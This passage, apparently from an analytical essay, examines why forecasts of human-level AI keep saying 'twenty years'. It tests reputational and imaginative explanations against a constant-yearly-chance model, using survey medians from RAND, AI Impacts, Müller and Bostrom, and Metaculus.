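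RAND also describes the surveys as showing a "consistent shift toward earlier estimates", but its own list does not quite fit this. Respondents to the first survey listed, by Müller and Bostrom, gave even odds by about mid-century, while the next entry, AI Impacts' 2016 survey, gives a later date of 2061. Müller and Bostrom's less demanding definition explains at least part of the difference. RAND quotes their wording when it discusses AI Impacts' results, which hides the change in definition.

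RAND says that language models wrote most of the text and that human researchers then checked every reference against its source. This makes such slips less surprising, because checking a source can confirm that it contains a claim but may not reveal that someone has since corrected the claim elsewhere. RAND still quotes the 2012 finding that expert predictions were "indistinguishable" from non-expert ones, ten years after Grace showed that the finding rested on a misread column.

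### Why twenty years might suit forecasters

Published predictions could still have stayed roughly the same number of years ahead, even though AI Impacts' surveys did not. In *Superintelligence* (2014), Nick Bostrom claims that the expected arrival date has moved back by one year per year since the 1940s. He argues that two decades should appeal to people who predict radical change because it is close enough to attract attention, yet far enough away that they can imagine several unknown breakthroughs happening first. A shorter forecast is easier to challenge, because a technology that will transform the world within five or ten years should already exist in some form. Like Armstrong and Sotala, he adds that the forecaster's career may be over before the prediction can fail.

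One of the two parts of Bostrom's explanation is that forecasters want to retire before anyone can prove them wrong. If so, the wait they predict should fall as their age rises. A thirty-year-old who plans to retire at sixty-five would need to predict a wait of at least 35 years, while a sixty-year-old would need to predict only five. In AI Impacts' version of the database, the correlation between age and predicted wait was close to zero, which is evidence against this part, although a few extreme dates could hide a real effect.

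Reputation should also matter little in surveys, where respondents are usually anonymous. Michie's respondents, whose median forecast was fifty years in 1972, and the researchers who said 45 years in 2016 had no audience to impress. Their longer forecasts could still fit the incentive explanation, since the pull towards twenty years should be strongest in public. But a gap between public statements and surveys would not show that anyone had adjusted a date for effect, because people who expect AI soon also have more reason to speak in public. AI Impacts considers the evidence for the incentive explanation weak.

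The other part, about what people can imagine, does not depend on age or on an audience, so neither finding counts against it. It is close to Muehlhauser's suggestion that people with no idea when a technology will arrive put it ten to fifty years away. A forecaster might sincerely feel in every decade that twenty years is enough time for ideas nobody has had yet. That feeling would be a poor basis for a forecast, because it would be the same whether or not the ideas were coming.

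### A steady chance of 3.4 per cent a year

A forecaster who thinks that AI depends on one discovery, with the same chance p of happening in any year, also has a good reason to keep saying "twenty years". If s years have already passed without the discovery, the chance that it takes more than t further years is

(1 − p)^(s + t) / (1 − p)^s = (1 − p)^t.

The s cancels out, so the years already spent waiting don't change the odds for the years ahead. With p at 3.4 per cent, the median remaining wait is always twenty years.

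This defence works only if the forecaster is certain that the annual chance of discovery is 3.4 per cent. At that rate, the chance of getting from 1960 to 2026 without the discovery was about 10 per cent. At 1 per cent a year it was about 51 per cent, so the long wait was about five times as likely at the lower rate.

A forecaster who in 1960 thought the two rates equally likely would have given a median wait of 35 years. By 2026, with no other evidence except that AI had not arrived, they would give the 3.4 per cent rate only about a one-in-six chance, and their median wait would be 56 years (own arithmetic). Someone who learns from AI's failure to arrive should therefore make the predicted date more than a year later each year. A forecaster who keeps saying exactly "twenty years" must either be ignoring that failure or have received encouraging evidence that happens to offset it.

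News is more likely to change the expected wait for AI than to leave it constant. If AI needs several discoveries instead of one, the wait should fall whenever one of them is made. Assuming the chance of AI arriving is the same every year, the medians in AI Impacts' surveys imply a yearly chance of about 1.5 per cent in 2016 and 3.8 per cent in 2024 (own arithmetic). Many respondents seem to have decided that something important had happened, whereas a person with a fixed belief in a steady chance would not have changed their estimate.

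Similar reasoning applies to Metaculus' "weakly general AI" question, where the forecast date moved sixteen months later over eleven months without such a system. If forecasters had simply assumed a constant chance of one arriving each month, the date would have moved eleven months. The Metaculus forecasters therefore also seem to have become slightly more pessimistic, or to have learned from the wait itself.

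### Telling the explanations apart

Someone protecting their reputation and someone who believes AI has the same chance of arriving each year can both give the same answer every year, but their answers to other questions should differ. The table compares them with a person who, like Kurzweil, expects AI at a fixed date, and all three start by saying "twenty years".

| Test | Protects a reputation | Believes in a steady chance | Expects a fixed date |
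|---|---|---|---|
| Ten years pass without AI or other news | Still says 20 years | Still says 20 years | Says 10 years |
| Researchers make a discovery that AI needs | Still says 20 years | Gives a shorter wait | Changes little if the trend already allowed for it |
| The forecaster answers anonymously | May give another date | Gives the same date | Gives the same date |
| An interviewer asks for the chance within three years | Has reason to keep it low | Says 10 per cent | Says close to zero |
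| An interviewer asks when AI is 90 per cent likely | Has no need of a particular answer | Says in about 66 years | Says soon after the 20 years |

The last two rows follow from assuming that the chance of human-level AI arriving is the same each year. The wait until AI is 10 per cent likely to have arrived is then about 0.15 times the median wait, and the wait until it is 90 per cent likely to have arrived is about 3.3 times the median.

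The 2023 survey closely fits the early part of this shape. Respondents gave high-level machine intelligence a 10 per cent chance of arriving by 2027 and a 50 per cent chance by 2047. With a median wait of 24 years, a steady yearly chance would put the 10 per cent date 3.6 years away, which is also 2027. For full automation, the survey's 10 per cent date was 2037 and its median was 2116. A steady yearly chance with that median also gives a 10 per cent date of 2037 (own arithmetic).

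Two points on a curve are weak evidence, however. An average over people who expect AI at very different times can have this shape even if each of them has a particular decade in mind. The researchers also moved their median by thirteen years between the 2022 and 2023 surveys, which a steady chance would not explain.

The answers of the most-cited scientists in Müller and Bostrom's survey do not fit a constant yearly chance of AI arriving. Muehlhauser reproduces their median answers, which were 2024 for a 10 per cent chance, 2050 for 50 per cent and 2070 for 90 per cent. Counting from 2013, these are waits of 11, 37 and 57 years. A constant yearly chance with the same 37-year median would give waits of about 6 years for 10 per cent and 123 years for 90 per cent (own arithmetic). These scientists apparently thought that AI was unlikely for a decade and then increasingly likely around the middle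 of the century, which is closer to expecting a date than to expecting a lucky discovery.

Forecasts about other technologies would provide a further test. Muehlhauser proposes collecting old long-term predictions about intercontinental missiles, space flight, self-driving cars and quantum computers. The yearly chance of success must have differed greatly between these technologies, so forecasters with a sound reason for each date should have predicted different waits. If they predicted "twenty years" for all four, and kept doing so as the years passed, a steady yearly chance of success would explain the pattern poorly, and the appeal of the number itself would explain it much better.
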